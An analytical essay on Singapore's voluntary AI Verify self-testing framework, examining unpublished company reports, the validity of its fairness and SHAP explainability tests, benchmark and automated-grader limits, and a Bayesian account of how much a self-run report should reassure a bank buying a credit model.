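*AI Verify users*, the Foundation's collection of company stories, has seven entries. *IBM's Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify* is the closest of these to the bank's situation, since IBM tried the pilot on credit risk. It includes examples of three kinds of chart, but no results for IBM's model. *Minimising Biases in Hiring* describes how X0PA, which sells software for shortlisting job candidates, used AI Verify to look for bias. It praises the "impressive reporting system" but gives no fairness figures. The story about STRIDES Digital, which predicts when electric-vehicle chargers will be free, has no test results either.

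Singapore Airlines had no technical results to publish. According to *From beta testing to success*, the early version of the software didn't support the type of model behind the airline's staff chatbot, so the airline used the framework and its process checks where it could. A company can therefore say it used AI Verify without having run any of the three technical tests.

The Foundation has published 17 case studies alongside *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (2025), but those come from a pilot in which outside specialists did the testing.

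A web search can miss a document, and companies may well show their reports to customers in private. A bank negotiating a large contract could probably get a report. Journalists, researchers and loan applicants lack that leverage. Even the bank would see only its own suppliers' reports, so it couldn't tell whether a four-point gap is typical.

Sharing the report is optional at every stage. IMDA says only that companies "can" share their reports. The AI Verify Foundation's 2025 framework goes a little further and includes a check on whether companies publish relevant information about the system and share reports with stakeholders. A company that does neither should answer "No", but nobody outside the company would see that answer because it would be in the unshared report.

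Voluntary schemes can have public registers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, invites companies to report on how they manage AI risks, and publishes each submission in full under the company's name. It does not verify the submissions, so they may be no more accurate than an AI Verify checklist. But anyone can see who took part, compare the answers and challenge a false one. Companies don't have to file their AI Verify reports, so even the Foundation may not know how many exist.

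## Why did Singapore choose self-testing, and what have users gained?

Singapore's officials presented self-testing as a first step. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article that introduced the pilot on the OECD's AI policy website, calls voluntary self-assessment "a start" and says the country would also need outside testers, consultants, researchers, and certification bodies to approve the testers' reports. The later steps have begun. The AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five outside testing firms in October 2026, according to Chee (2026) in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*.

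The choice also fits Singapore's general approach to regulating AI. *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance* (Yeong, 2022), a set of slides by a senior official, describes voluntary guidance that relies on companies to hold themselves accountable, and contrasts it with the European Union's plan to require conformity assessments for high-risk AI. The Future of Privacy Forum gives two practical reasons for regulating lightly: the government sees AI as a key to economic growth and doesn't want to drive away investment, and the country is small, so it is more likely to adapt to other countries' AI rules than to set rules for them.

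### The case for starting with self-testing

The most practical argument for self-testing with AI Verify is that neither the data nor the model has to leave the seller's computers. Testing the credit model from the bank's example takes a large set of loan records, with borrowers' incomes and repayment histories, and access to a model that may be the seller's most valuable asset. The Ministry of Communications and Information described self-testing as a way to respect companies' commercial requirements while giving them "a common basis to declare results". A seller that would never send its model to an outside tester might agree to test it itself, which probably mattered a great deal for a pilot that depended on volunteers.

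But this is an argument for testing on the company's premises, whoever does it. An auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement, run the Toolkit on the company's computers and leave with only the results. The AI Verify Foundation says it designed the Toolkit to support independent testing as well as self-assessment.

But auditors charge fees that a small firm may not be able to afford. The Foundation gives the Toolkit away under an open-source license, and the Future of Privacy Forum considered free or low-cost access critical to its success. Companies still have to pay for staff time. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the hiring-software company X0PA spent about two weeks learning what AI Verify offered and what files it needed. Singapore Airlines spent a "substantial amount of time" learning the framework, preparing a computing environment and documenting its findings. Two weeks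 is a significant expense for a firm with three engineers, but it is probably cheaper than designing tests from scratch. The article on the OECD's website predicted that some companies would lack the expertise or resources to test their own systems and would need consultants.

Officials also wanted companies and regulators to agree on terms and methods before anyone wrote binding standards. If one lender reports a gap in approval rates and another reports a gap in false positive rates, a regulator can't compare them or set one limit for both. AI Verify gives both lenders the same metrics and definitions to choose from. Some evidence suggests this approach has worked. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced that the country had proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative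 AI. The proposal builds on the AI Verify Toolkit and the Starter Kit, and is meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare.

Setting pass marks in 2022 would have been risky. The model in the earlier example had equal error rates for men and women but approved 76 of 100 men and 62 of 100 women. It would have failed a rule limiting the gap in approval rates to ten percentage points but passed one limiting the gap in error rates. If Singapore had picked the wrong rule, sellers would have adjusted their models to satisfy it, and the government might have struggled to withdraw the rule once companies had paid to comply. OpenAI also released ChatGPT six months after AI Verify's launch, and a limit written for models that sort loan applicants would have been of little use for chatbots.

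Singapore planned to add benchmarks later. In *How Singapore is developing trustworthy AI*, Yeong, Lee and Tan (2023) hoped that companies using AI Verify would together develop benchmarks for acceptable performance in each sector. *Singapore launches AI Verify to promote transparency and invites organisations to pilot*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, lists "metrics and thresholds" among the matters on which IMDA wanted to start building industry consensus. More than four years after the launch, the Toolkit's fairness test still has no threshold. One likely reason is that companies would need to share their test results to develop common benchmarks, and they don't have to send them to IMDA.

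A company can set its own pass mark without waiting for a national one. Teo (2022), the minister responsible, described companies showing that their systems "meet performance benchmarks they have declared" in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference*. Under that plan, the seller could promise before testing to keep its fairness gap to two percentage points or less. The model could then fail, and the bank could judge whether two points was strict enough. The Foundation's sample report contains no such declaration. A useful part of the minister's plan seems to have been lost, even though it would have required little effort and no agreement on the best metric.

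The last argument is that AI Verify saves companies from doing the same work twice. According to the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked on two "crosswalks", released in 2023 and 2025, which match items in one framework with the corresponding items in another. If the seller has written down who is responsible for its credit model, it can use the same document for both frameworks. The Foundation has also published a mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI.

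These mappings reduce paperwork, but checks done under one framework don't count under another. A company that wants ISO/IEC 42001 certification still needs an outside auditor, and a completed AI Verify checklist can at most help it prepare. The Foundation promotes the mappings as a way for businesses to meet their AI safety "obligations" in both countries. But NIST's framework is also voluntary, so the saving depends largely on how many customers ask companies to follow it.

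### What named users learned or changed

When Singapore launched the pilot, it published statements from 11 organizations in IMDA's *Annex A* (2022). The statements are positive but mostly general. The founder of UCARE.AI, a health-technology company, predicted that the framework would be "valuable to many organisations". Singapore Airlines said it had gained insights that enhanced its digital capabilities. X0PA came closest to describing a change, saying that the work enabled it to bring some best practices into its governance processes. None of the 11 organizations mentions a fault that testing found in a product, though companies would be unlikely to report one in a launch announcement.

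The user stories that the AI Verify Foundation has published since then are more informative. Two of the seven are about Resaro, a testing firm. One describes its contributions to open-source software, and the other its outside test of a Singapore Airlines search assistant. The remaining five are about companies using AI Verify on their own systems.

Singapore Airlines' story is the most specific about what changed. According to the AI Verify Foundation, after working through the process checks for Joey, its human-resources chatbot, the airline changed its development process to test for the relevant principles at different stages. It also improved its model card (a short document describing a model's purpose and limitations) and added a visual aid showing how well a model could be explained.

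Those are real changes in how the airline develops AI. The story doesn't mention any change to Joey itself, so an employee asking about parental leave may have received the same answer before and after these changes.

X0PA may have changed its product. The company built a data pipeline to produce files in AI Verify's format so it can check for bias at any time, and it has kept using the tool. It says the fairness metrics helped it identify where bias might occur and choose which inputs to train the model on. If a test led X0PA to drop an input that disadvantaged women, for example, some job seekers are better off. But the story doesn't name any input that X0PA dropped or give the gap between groups before and after any change.

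X0PA AI markets itself as "AI VERIFY certified" and describes this as an ethical AI certification that no other hiring platform has. The Foundation's story describes X0PA running its own fairness checks and mentions no outside certifier. Under ISO/IEC's terms, a company cannot certify itself. An employer who read only X0PA's website would probably assume that someone outside the company had examined the software.

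The other companies' published comments are mostly endorsements. The AI Verify Foundation reports that IBM, which tried the pilot on credit risk, called AI Verify "a good start" and thought the robustness, explainability and fairness tests could benefit from more international work. This is useful feedback on the tool, but it doesn't show that IBM's credit model improved. STRIDES Digital, the electric-vehicle charging company, says the framework helps it handle data responsibly, according to the foundation. Dell, on the foundation's Toolkit page, praises "a unified framework" for building "honest, fair and equitable systems", which could describe almost any responsible-AI product.

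An IMDA program that mentored companies on AI safety provides a clearer example of a better product. One participant, CREX, reported that it had reduced the risk of hallucinations by adding human oversight and grounding (tying a model's answers to source material), and that it needed much less time to find and fix problems. Because CREX had mentors, its experience is better evidence for testing with expert help than for giving companies free software to use on their own.

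In all of these accounts, companies describe their own work, either on their own websites or on those of organizations that promote the tools. A firm that tried AI Verify, learned nothing and gave up would be unlikely to appear there.

### How many companies use it

There seems to be no public count of the companies that have completed an AI Verify test. The Edge Singapore reported in 2023 that the pilot had attracted interest from more than 50 companies, including Hitachi and UBS, but some of them may never have run a test.

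The AI Verify Foundation had more than 60 general members in 2023, according to The Edge Singapore. The only recent figure, more than 180, comes from a vendor's page, Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Verify Testing Ecosystem*. If that figure is right, general membership has roughly tripled in three years. The foundation also has nine premier members, up from seven, of which Amazon Web Services, Dell and Resaro are new.

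Membership is weak evidence that a firm uses the tools, though. The AI Verify Foundation's *What Our General Members Say* includes statements from a trade association, the Asia Internet Coalition, and from many firms that sell AI testing or governance services, such as Advai and Armilla. These firms could have good commercial reasons to join, including access to customers and influence over the tools, even if they never test their own products. Some members do plan to use the software. Amdocs, for example, says it will build the Toolkit into its services.

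The Toolkit's technical limits probably held back adoption. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) says that the software supported supervised-learning models, which learn from examples with known answers, such as a credit model trained on past loans. That excluded the generative AI that companies were rushing to try that year. Project Moonshot has since filled part of the gap. Chee reports that IMDA added a starter kit for AI agents in October 2026, which covers both the steps an agent takes and whether it reaches the right outcome.

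Outside programmers were also slow to help. Early on, the Toolkit had only 14 active contributors on GitHub, which hosts its code. This was a weakness because the Toolkit's developers hoped a worldwide community would extend its tests.

For a company with a traditional model, the shortage of practical examples may be a bigger obstacle. A risk manager deciding whether to spend two weeks on AI Verify would want to see what a similar company tested, what it found and what its managers did next. The published stories rarely include that much detail.

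### Can learning be worthwhile if nobody outside sees it?

Companies may learn more from testing than the thin public record shows. A seller that found a serious bias in its credit model would have good reason to fix it quietly. Suppose the seller finds that its model wrongly declines 200 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants under 25, and retraining reduces the number to 120. Then 80 more of every 1,000 get loans, even if no one outside the company sees the test report.

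Keeping results private may even encourage this kind of learning. If the seller had to publish its first result, it might choose easier test records or avoid comparing age groups. A private test lets the seller's staff look for problems without revealing them to competitors.

AI Verify can also bring more people inside the company into the discussion. Earlier free fairness tools, including IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, are programming libraries, which suit data scientists better than managers. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the Toolkit packages them with a guided interface and a summary report. A compliance officer who can't write code could read the report and ask the developers why the model turns down so many creditworthy young people. That would be a real improvement in a company where only the developers had examined the model.

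The seller might still see the figure of 200, decide that retraining would cost too much, and sell the model as it is. A seller with a good data science team might also have found the problem without AI Verify, in which case the tool contributed little to the fix.

But suppose AI Verify did prompt the seller to find and fix the problem. The bank would still have no more reason to trust the seller, because it knows neither the 200 nor the 120. The seller could assure the bank by sharing both figures, explaining how it chose the test records, and letting the bank's analysts rerun the test. That would mean giving up some of the privacy that made it comfortable looking for the problem.

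The lack of public reports matters because the government launched AI Verify for companies that want to demonstrate responsible AI to other people. A company cannot demonstrate anything to a bank with a test result that the bank never sees. The lack of reports would hardly matter if Singapore defended AI Verify purely as a free quality-control tool, because the right measure of success would then be how many faults companies found and fixed.

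## Do the tests measure what their names promise?

A company can run a fairness test honestly, on good data, and still learn little about whether its model is fair. A test is valid if it measures what people use it to measure. Bathroom scales may measure weight to the nearest 100 grams, but they are a poor test of fitness. If AI Verify's tests have a similar problem, a seller that uses them privately may look for the wrong faults, and a bank that reads the results may draw the wrong conclusions.

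In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, for example, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied software that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. The software predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how sick they were. Care for Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so a test that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong. But the Black patients were considerably sicker, because the health system spent less on them than on white patients with similar needs.

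AI Verify's fairness and explainability tests measure less than their names suggest. Yeong's slides describe the fairness test as checking that the sensitive attributes a company specifies "do not contribute" to bias in its model. The test compares error rates between groups, so it cannot show what caused a gap. Error rates for men and women could be equal even if a model uses gender, or very unequal even if it is not given gender as an input. The AI Verify Foundation's sample report lists explainability under understanding how AI models reach decisions, but its chart only ranks the model's inputs by their average effect.

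### What the World Privacy Forum found

The most direct criticism of government toolkits on these grounds comes from the World Privacy Forum, an American nonprofit research group. Its report *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) reviewed tools that governments and international bodies offer for assessing AI. Of these tools, more than 38% mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that academic researchers had criticized. Two are the explanation methods SHAP, which AI Verify uses, and LIME, which approximates a model's behavior around a single prediction with a simpler model. The third is the "four-fifths rule" from American employment law.

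The review covered 18 tools, so 38% is seven of them. Andrews reports in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that six cited SHAP or LIME.

The 38% figure includes tools that only mention a disputed method. For example, an Indian government think tank referred briefly to SHAP and LIME in a paper on responsible AI. That is much less serious than telling companies to rely on them, so the figure doesn't show that more than a third of the tools produce misleading results. The criticism applies more strongly to AI Verify, which uses SHAP as its explainability test.

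The four-fifths rule comes from American hiring guidelines issued in 1978. If an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group, enforcement agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions, and in 2023 the chair of one of these agencies described the rule as just "a check" made at the start of an investigation. According to Kaye and Dixon, programmers have nonetheless built the 80% figure into fairness software, which companies use outside hiring and outside the United States.

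This could mislead a bank. The credit model that approved 76 of 100 men and 62 of 100 women would pass, because 62 is about 82% of 76. Yet a firm that hired four of five male applicants and three of five female applicants would fail, even though hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal.

AI Verify's connection to the 80% rule is less direct than its connection to SHAP. In the interview *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024), Kaye said that AI Verify had at some point incorporated an IBM component that measures disparate impact and includes a "disparate impact remover" based on the rule. Andrews lists IBM's AI Fairness 360, one of the libraries AI Verify packages, among the tools that refer to the rule. But a remover changes data to narrow the gap between groups, while AI Verify's fairness test measures the gap and sets no threshold. Criticism of the rule therefore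 probably has little bearing on the figures a bank would read.

Kaye also told Hendrix that there was "really good work being done" and that the review's overall picture had many positives. The World Privacy Forum has since made a podcast series about AI Verify. Its notes, in *The Evolution of Singapore's AI Verify Episode II* (2026), describe the project as influential and open to testing and iteration, but acknowledge that some people might find it rushed or question how closely it works with industry.

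Kaye (2025) also studied what happens when governments put such tools to use, comparing tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore in *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*. She found that people could apply and interpret the metrics better and that organizations could improve how they implement the tools. She also examined users' interests and motivations. She concluded that governments should assess their tools before releasing them, but that some faults may appear only in use.

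That conclusion gives some support to Singapore's decision to release a pilot early and improve it. But this approach works only if somebody notices the faults and reports them. Canadian agencies publish the results of their algorithmic impact assessments, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance*, and the government has revised the assessment's criteria and scoring since 2019. AI Verify's users can keep their results private, so an outside researcher has much less chance of spotting a misleading metric.

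Practical use can also reveal problems that have little to do with statistics. When Chile's social security and medical insurance agency used the country's new template for buying AI, its staff had to work out how much weight to give discriminatory impacts relative to the vendor's price, which even a valid fairness figure would not have settled.

### What a SHAP chart can show

The technical dispute over SHAP is partly about what makes an input "important". Suppose a model predicts a 40% chance of default for everyone in one district and 20% for everyone in another, with half the applicants in each. The data also include race, which the model ignores. Everyone in the first district is Black and everyone in the second is white.

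A Black applicant's prediction is ten percentage points above the average of 30%. One version of SHAP changes race and district independently. Changing race doesn't affect the prediction, so district gets all ten points and race gets none. Another version measures how much each fact would help someone guess the prediction. The applicant's race reveals the district, so race and district get five points each.

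Both answers are correct, because the model doesn't use race but race does predict its output. A bank that saw a zero beside race, though, might conclude that the model treated Black and white applicants alike, even though it gave every Black applicant twice the predicted risk it gave white applicants. SHAP software that uses a background dataset, as AI Verify's does, generally gives zero.

SHAP's defenders reply that users should choose the version that suits their question. Chen, Janizek, and SHAP's creators, Lundberg and Lee, make this argument in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), using credit risk as one example. A lender that wants to explain what its model does should use the version that gives credit only to inputs the model uses. A biologist looking for genes linked to a disease may prefer the version that shares credit among related inputs.

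This seems a good answer to the charge that SHAP is arbitrary, but it doesn't help a reader who has only a bar chart and doesn't know which question the software was used to answer.

Kaye and Dixon also object that the modeler decides which inputs count as separate "players". Suppose income contributes 12 points to predictions on average and age contributes eight. If the seller records income both monthly and annually, and its model relies equally on the two columns, each gets six points. Age then tops the chart, though the model treats every applicant as before.

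Kaye and Dixon also argue that SHAP and LIME can mislead because they approximate complicated models with simple linear ones. That describes LIME better than SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the model's inputs. But the result can omit how inputs interact. If a model adds 20 points of risk only for people who are both under 25 and new to the country, SHAP divides the 20 points between age and time in the country, and its chart wouldn't show that neither matters without the other.

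Averaging over many applicants also hides large effects on a few of them. A fraud flag that adds 50 points to the predicted risk of one applicant in 100 has an average effect of about one point. It would rank below an input that moves everyone's prediction by two points, even though it probably decides the outcome for the person with the flag.

These problems are smaller for simple models. In a linear model, an input's SHAP value is usually its weight multiplied by how far the applicant is from the average on that input. A seller with such a model could give the bank the weights, which would be more informative than the chart. Sellers are more tempted to use SHAP for complicated models, which have no short list of weights to share, but its charts also leave out the most about those models.

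Even specialists misread the results. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately describe what the values represented, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. A bank's credit committee would probably interpret the values no more accurately.

SHAP seems to measure something real but narrower than explainability. A bar labeled "average effect of this input on the model's predictions" would be accurate. It could still show the bank that a model uses race, as the sample report's chart did. But it wouldn't show a rejected applicant why she was turned down or what she could change to get a loan.

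### One model, several answers about fairness

The fairness test has a different problem. Its measures can give conflicting results for the same model, as they did for the men and women in the earlier example, and the conflict can be greater when the groups' default rates are further apart. Suppose a credit model assesses two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 50 people would default, and in group B, 20 would. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the people who would default and 20% of those who would repay, and the bank declines everyone it flags.

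| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Defaulters flagged | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Good borrowers flagged | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Total declined | 50 | 32 |
| False discovery rate (share of declined applicants who would have repaid) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Total approved | 50 | 68 |

If the seller reports error rates, the gap between the groups is zero. If it reports the false discovery rate, the gap is 0.30 and group B looks badly treated, since half the group B applicants the bank declined would have repaid. If it reports approval rates, group A looks badly treated, since the bank approves 50% of group A's applicants and 68% of group B's, which fails the four-fifths rule.

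All of these figures are correct. Without manipulating any data, the seller could choose a measure that shows perfect equality or one that shows a large gap in either direction.

The false discovery rates differ because the groups contain different numbers of defaulters. For any group:

wrong flags ÷ correct flags = (good borrowers ÷ defaulters) × (share of good borrowers flagged ÷ share of defaulters flagged)

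The last bracket is 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25, for both groups. Group A has one good borrower for every defaulter, so it gets 0.25 wrong flags for every correct one. Group B has four, so it gets one wrong flag for every correct one.

The seller could lower group B's false discovery rate to 0.20, but only by giving up the equal error rates. If the model still caught 16 of group B's defaulters, it could wrongly flag at most four of the group's good borrowers, or 5%. Good borrowers in group A would then be four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B.

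*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses an equation of this kind to show that the conflict is general. When the outcome is more common in one group than another, an imperfect model cannot have both equal error rates and equal false discovery rates across the groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for models that produce a score. If a given score means the same chance of default in two groups, the groups cannot have equal average scores both among defaulters and among non-defaulters, unless they default at equal rates or the model predicts perfectly.

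A dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, prompted much of this work. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high-risk. COMPAS's maker replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both claims could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the races.

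Fairness tests are still useful despite the impossibility results. If the bank mainly wants to avoid turning away people who would repay, the share of good borrowers flagged is a sensible measure, and a gap of zero between the groups is good news. The difference in false discovery rates would then mostly reflect that group B has more good borrowers. But the bank has to decide which error matters most before it sees the figures.

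Kaye and Dixon report that under Chile's guidance on buying AI for the public sector, the purchasing agency proposes suitable metrics and then settles on them with the vendor. This seems better than leaving the choice to the vendor, though a buyer's interests can also differ from those of the people its model scores. A bank, for example, may care more about avoiding bad loans than about turning away good borrowers.

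Even a well-chosen metric can miss unfairness if the company compares the wrong groups. Computer scientists call one version of this "fairness gerrymandering". Suppose a model wrongly declines 20% of creditworthy Black women and white men, but no creditworthy Black men or white women, and the four groups are the same size. Comparing men with women, or Black applicants with white applicants, would show no gap, because the rate is 10% for each. The bank should ask for results on combinations of groups, provided each has enough people to give a reliable figure.

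Researchers in fields with more experience of testing haven't settled on the right measures either. *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics* summarizes a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* that found 63 fairness metrics in 42 publications on medical prediction models. Many had no clear clinical validation, so a hospital couldn't assume that a better score meant fairer treatment.

### Benchmarks and automated graders

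Generative AI makes validity harder to establish, because a chatbot can be unsafe in many more ways than a credit model can be wrong. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) compares Project Moonshot's benchmarks to exam questions. The comparison is apt because a teacher can judge students' knowledge of a whole subject from an exam only if the questions sample the subject fairly and the students haven't seen them beforehand.

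A bank's chatbot might refuse every direct request for another customer's balance but reveal it during a long conversation about a joint account. A data disclosure test that asks only single questions would miss this. A chatbot that refused to answer anything would be useless to customers but would do very well on the same test.

These weaknesses are common among benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. They found problems in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. A company that picks a published benchmark therefore can't assume that anyone has shown it measures "safety".

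Singapore has recognized part of the problem. Kaye and Dixon note that its own catalogue of methods for evaluating generative AI includes a warning that these methods tend to be Western-centric. The Foundation's question about nasi lemak, a coconut rice dish, is a sensible response, but a chatbot can answer questions about the dish correctly and still give a Malay-speaking customer bad advice about a loan.

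A language model that grades the responses, as GPT-4o does in the Foundation's example, adds its own errors. Suppose a chatbot leaks data in 2% of its responses, and the grader misses half of the leaks and wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses. The grader would flag about 4% of this chatbot's responses, compared with 3% for a chatbot that never leaked anything. With 200 prompts, that is about eight flags against six. Such a small difference could easily be chance, so the test would barely distinguish a dangerous product from a safe one.

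Those error rates are invented, but real graders can do worse. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) tested models that judge whether other models' answers are harmful. When only the style of the answers changed, the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. Some deliberately altered answers fooled certain judges every time. Newer models may well be better graders, but a company can only find out how good its grader is by having people check a sample of its verdicts. The company should give the bank the results of that check along with the score.

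Fairness metrics are especially hard to carry over to generative AI. The organizers of a 2024 workshop, *Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Metrics and Evaluation*, considered it still unclear how to apply metrics designed for prediction and classification to large generative models. A company can compare a credit model's single decision about a borrower with that person's later repayments, but it has no equivalent record of what a chatbot should have written to each customer.

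### Outside testers have the same instruments

Hiring an independent tester wouldn't solve any of these problems by itself. A laboratory that reran the two-group test would also find no gap in error rates, because the seller had calculated it correctly. The rerun could rule out a mistake or a lie, but the bank would still have only one of several possible answers about fairness.

An outside tester may also have a reason to choose a convenient measure. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, an opinion piece in ICLR Blogposts, argues that auditors feel pressure to select metrics that make their clients look acceptable. Among other remedies, it suggests requiring a company to justify deployment in writing if a model exceeds a set limit, for example if one group's false positive rate is more than 20% higher than another's. That would catch some bad models, but the two-group model would pass because its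 false positive rates are identical.

Outsiders can do more if asked to examine the measure as well as the model. Kaye and Dixon recommend "measurement modeling", which means stating what a metric is supposed to capture and checking whether it does. They cite an audit of two systems that predicted job applicants' personalities, which found the results so unstable that neither system could count as a valid test. A bank would have to request this scrutiny, because a tester contracted to run AI Verify can fulfill that contract without checking whether the tests suit the bank's loans.

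## How much should a favorable self-run report change an outsider's mind?

A favorable report should raise the bank's confidence in a credit model only if good models get favorable reports more often than bad ones do. The size of the increase should depend on how much more often they do, and on how confident the bank already was.

Suppose 70 of every 100 credit models on the market are sound, meaning they would work acceptably on the bank's applicants. A fairness test gives a good result for 90% of the sound models and 30% of the unsound ones. Each seller fixes the test records, the metric and the pass mark in advance, runs the test once and reports the result honestly. Good results go to 63 of the 70 sound models and 9 of the 30 unsound ones. Of the 72 models with good results, 63 are sound, so a good result raises the bank's confidence that a model is sound from 70% to 87.5%.

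That could decide whether the bank buys the model. If an unsound model would cost the bank six times what a sound one would earn, it should buy only if it is more than about 86% confident that the model is sound.

The same calculation is easier to adjust when written as odds (this is Bayes' rule):

odds after the report = odds before × (share of sound models that look good ÷ share of unsound models that look good)

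Suppose a bank puts the odds that a model is sound at 7 to 3, and that sound models get a favorable report 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%. A favorable report then multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3, which makes them 21 to 3, a probability of 87.5%. This ratio measures how strong the evidence is. If it were 1, unsound models would look good as often as sound ones, and any reassurance the bank took from the report would be assurance theater.

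### Testing until the result looks good

Now suppose the seller may try five configurations, such as five sets of test records, and publish the best result. If the results are independent, an unsound model fails all five only 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power), so it has at least one good result to publish 83% of the time. A sound model almost always has one. The bracket therefore falls to about 1.2, and the bank's confidence rises only to about 74%, which is too low to justify buying.

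| Tries allowed | Sound models that look good | Unsound models that look good | Confidence after a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 82% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 83% | 74% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 97% | 71% |

The seller doesn't have to intend to deceive. A team might get a bad result, suspect that something was wrong with the records, test on another set, and stop once the result looks good. If its model is unsound, it has the same 83% chance of passing within five tries. The AI Verify Foundation's sample report has no count of earlier runs.

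The least realistic assumption behind these figures is probably that the tries are independent. Five samples of loans from the same lender will tend to agree, as will some of the Toolkit's ten fairness metrics when it calculates them from the same predictions. If all five tries always agreed, confidence would stay at 87.5%. Real cases should fall between 74% and 87.5%.

The bank's confidence after a good result also depends on the share of models that are sound to begin with. If only 30% were sound, a good result on a single fixed test would raise confidence to 56%, and a good result chosen as the best of five would raise it to 34%. The test may also be weaker than the example assumes. If it measures the wrong thing and 60% of unsound models get a good result, then even a good result on a single fixed test raises the bank's confidence to only 78%, using the example's original share of sound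 models.

Suppose one in ten sellers with an unsound model would invent a good result, and everyone else runs the fixed test once. A bank's confidence in the model after a good result would still be 85%. On these numbers, the bank should worry more about routine retesting, which many honest people would consider harmless, than about occasional fraud.

Running five tests is a good idea if the bank sees all five results. If the tests are independent, four good results would raise the bank's confidence to 96%, while only one would lower it to less than 1%. If the seller publishes only its best result, the bank sees the same report in both cases.

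Even a seller that discloses everything can gain by choosing the test. *Bayesian Persuasion*, by Kamenica and Gentzkow, gives the example of a prosecutor who must by law report the full results of an investigation but can decide what to investigate. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works and still convicts all 60, although she would have convicted nobody without it. A seller that picks its own fairness metric has a similar advantage, unless the bank insists on a different one.

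### Should silence count against a seller?

A bank can also draw conclusions about sellers that don't share their results. In the single-test example, 28 of the 100 sellers get a bad result. If they all stay silent and the rest publish, only 7 of the 28 silent sellers have sound models, so the bank should be 25% confident that a silent seller's model is sound. When results have many grades, the best of the silent sellers would rather publish than be grouped with the worst. Once they publish, the average result among the remaining silent sellers falls, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to publish too. Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked perfectly, only the sellers with the worst results would have nothing to gain by publishing.

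*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to show that the argument can work even with a single seller. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted the apples inside. The seller cannot lie but may be vague. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have gained by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the exact number.

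Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of his data about a product but may not misreport it. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is bad, so he discloses everything.

No full AI Verify report on a real product appears to be public, which suggests that buyers don't punish companies for keeping their reports private. If they did, Singapore would hardly need a rule on publication. Such pressure from buyers works only under several conditions, and AI Verify meets few of them.

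| Condition | Why the argument needs it | Does AI Verify meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can catch a false statement cheaply | Otherwise sellers with poor products could claim good results | Partly. A bank can test a model on its own records, but the seller keeps the documents behind each "Yes" |
| Disclosure costs little | Otherwise a good seller might stay silent to save money | Partly. The software is free, but testing takes staff time and publication may reveal trade secrets |
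| Buyers know that the seller has the information | Otherwise silence might mean that the seller never tested | No. There is no public list of companies that have run the tests |
| Buyers can tell when the seller holds something back | Otherwise the seller can publish some results and hide others | No. The company chooses which results go into the report |
| Everyone agrees which results are better | Otherwise no result is clearly good or bad news | Partly. Higher accuracy is better, but fairness metrics conflict and have no pass mark |
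| Buyers are suspicious of silence | Otherwise sellers with bad results lose nothing by keeping quiet | Uncertain |

The third condition makes a large difference. Suppose only 10 of the 100 sellers run the test, and sellers of sound and unsound models are equally likely to do so. The silent group is then 90 sellers that never tested and about three that got a bad result. A bank's confidence in a silent seller should fall only from 70% to 69%, so withholding a bad result does a seller little harm.

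One argument for giving the software away is that it could make testing common. If nearly every seller of credit models tested them, and buyers knew it, a seller with no report would look suspicious. Singapore has made testing cheaper, but without a count of users, a bank cannot tell whether a missing report is unusual.

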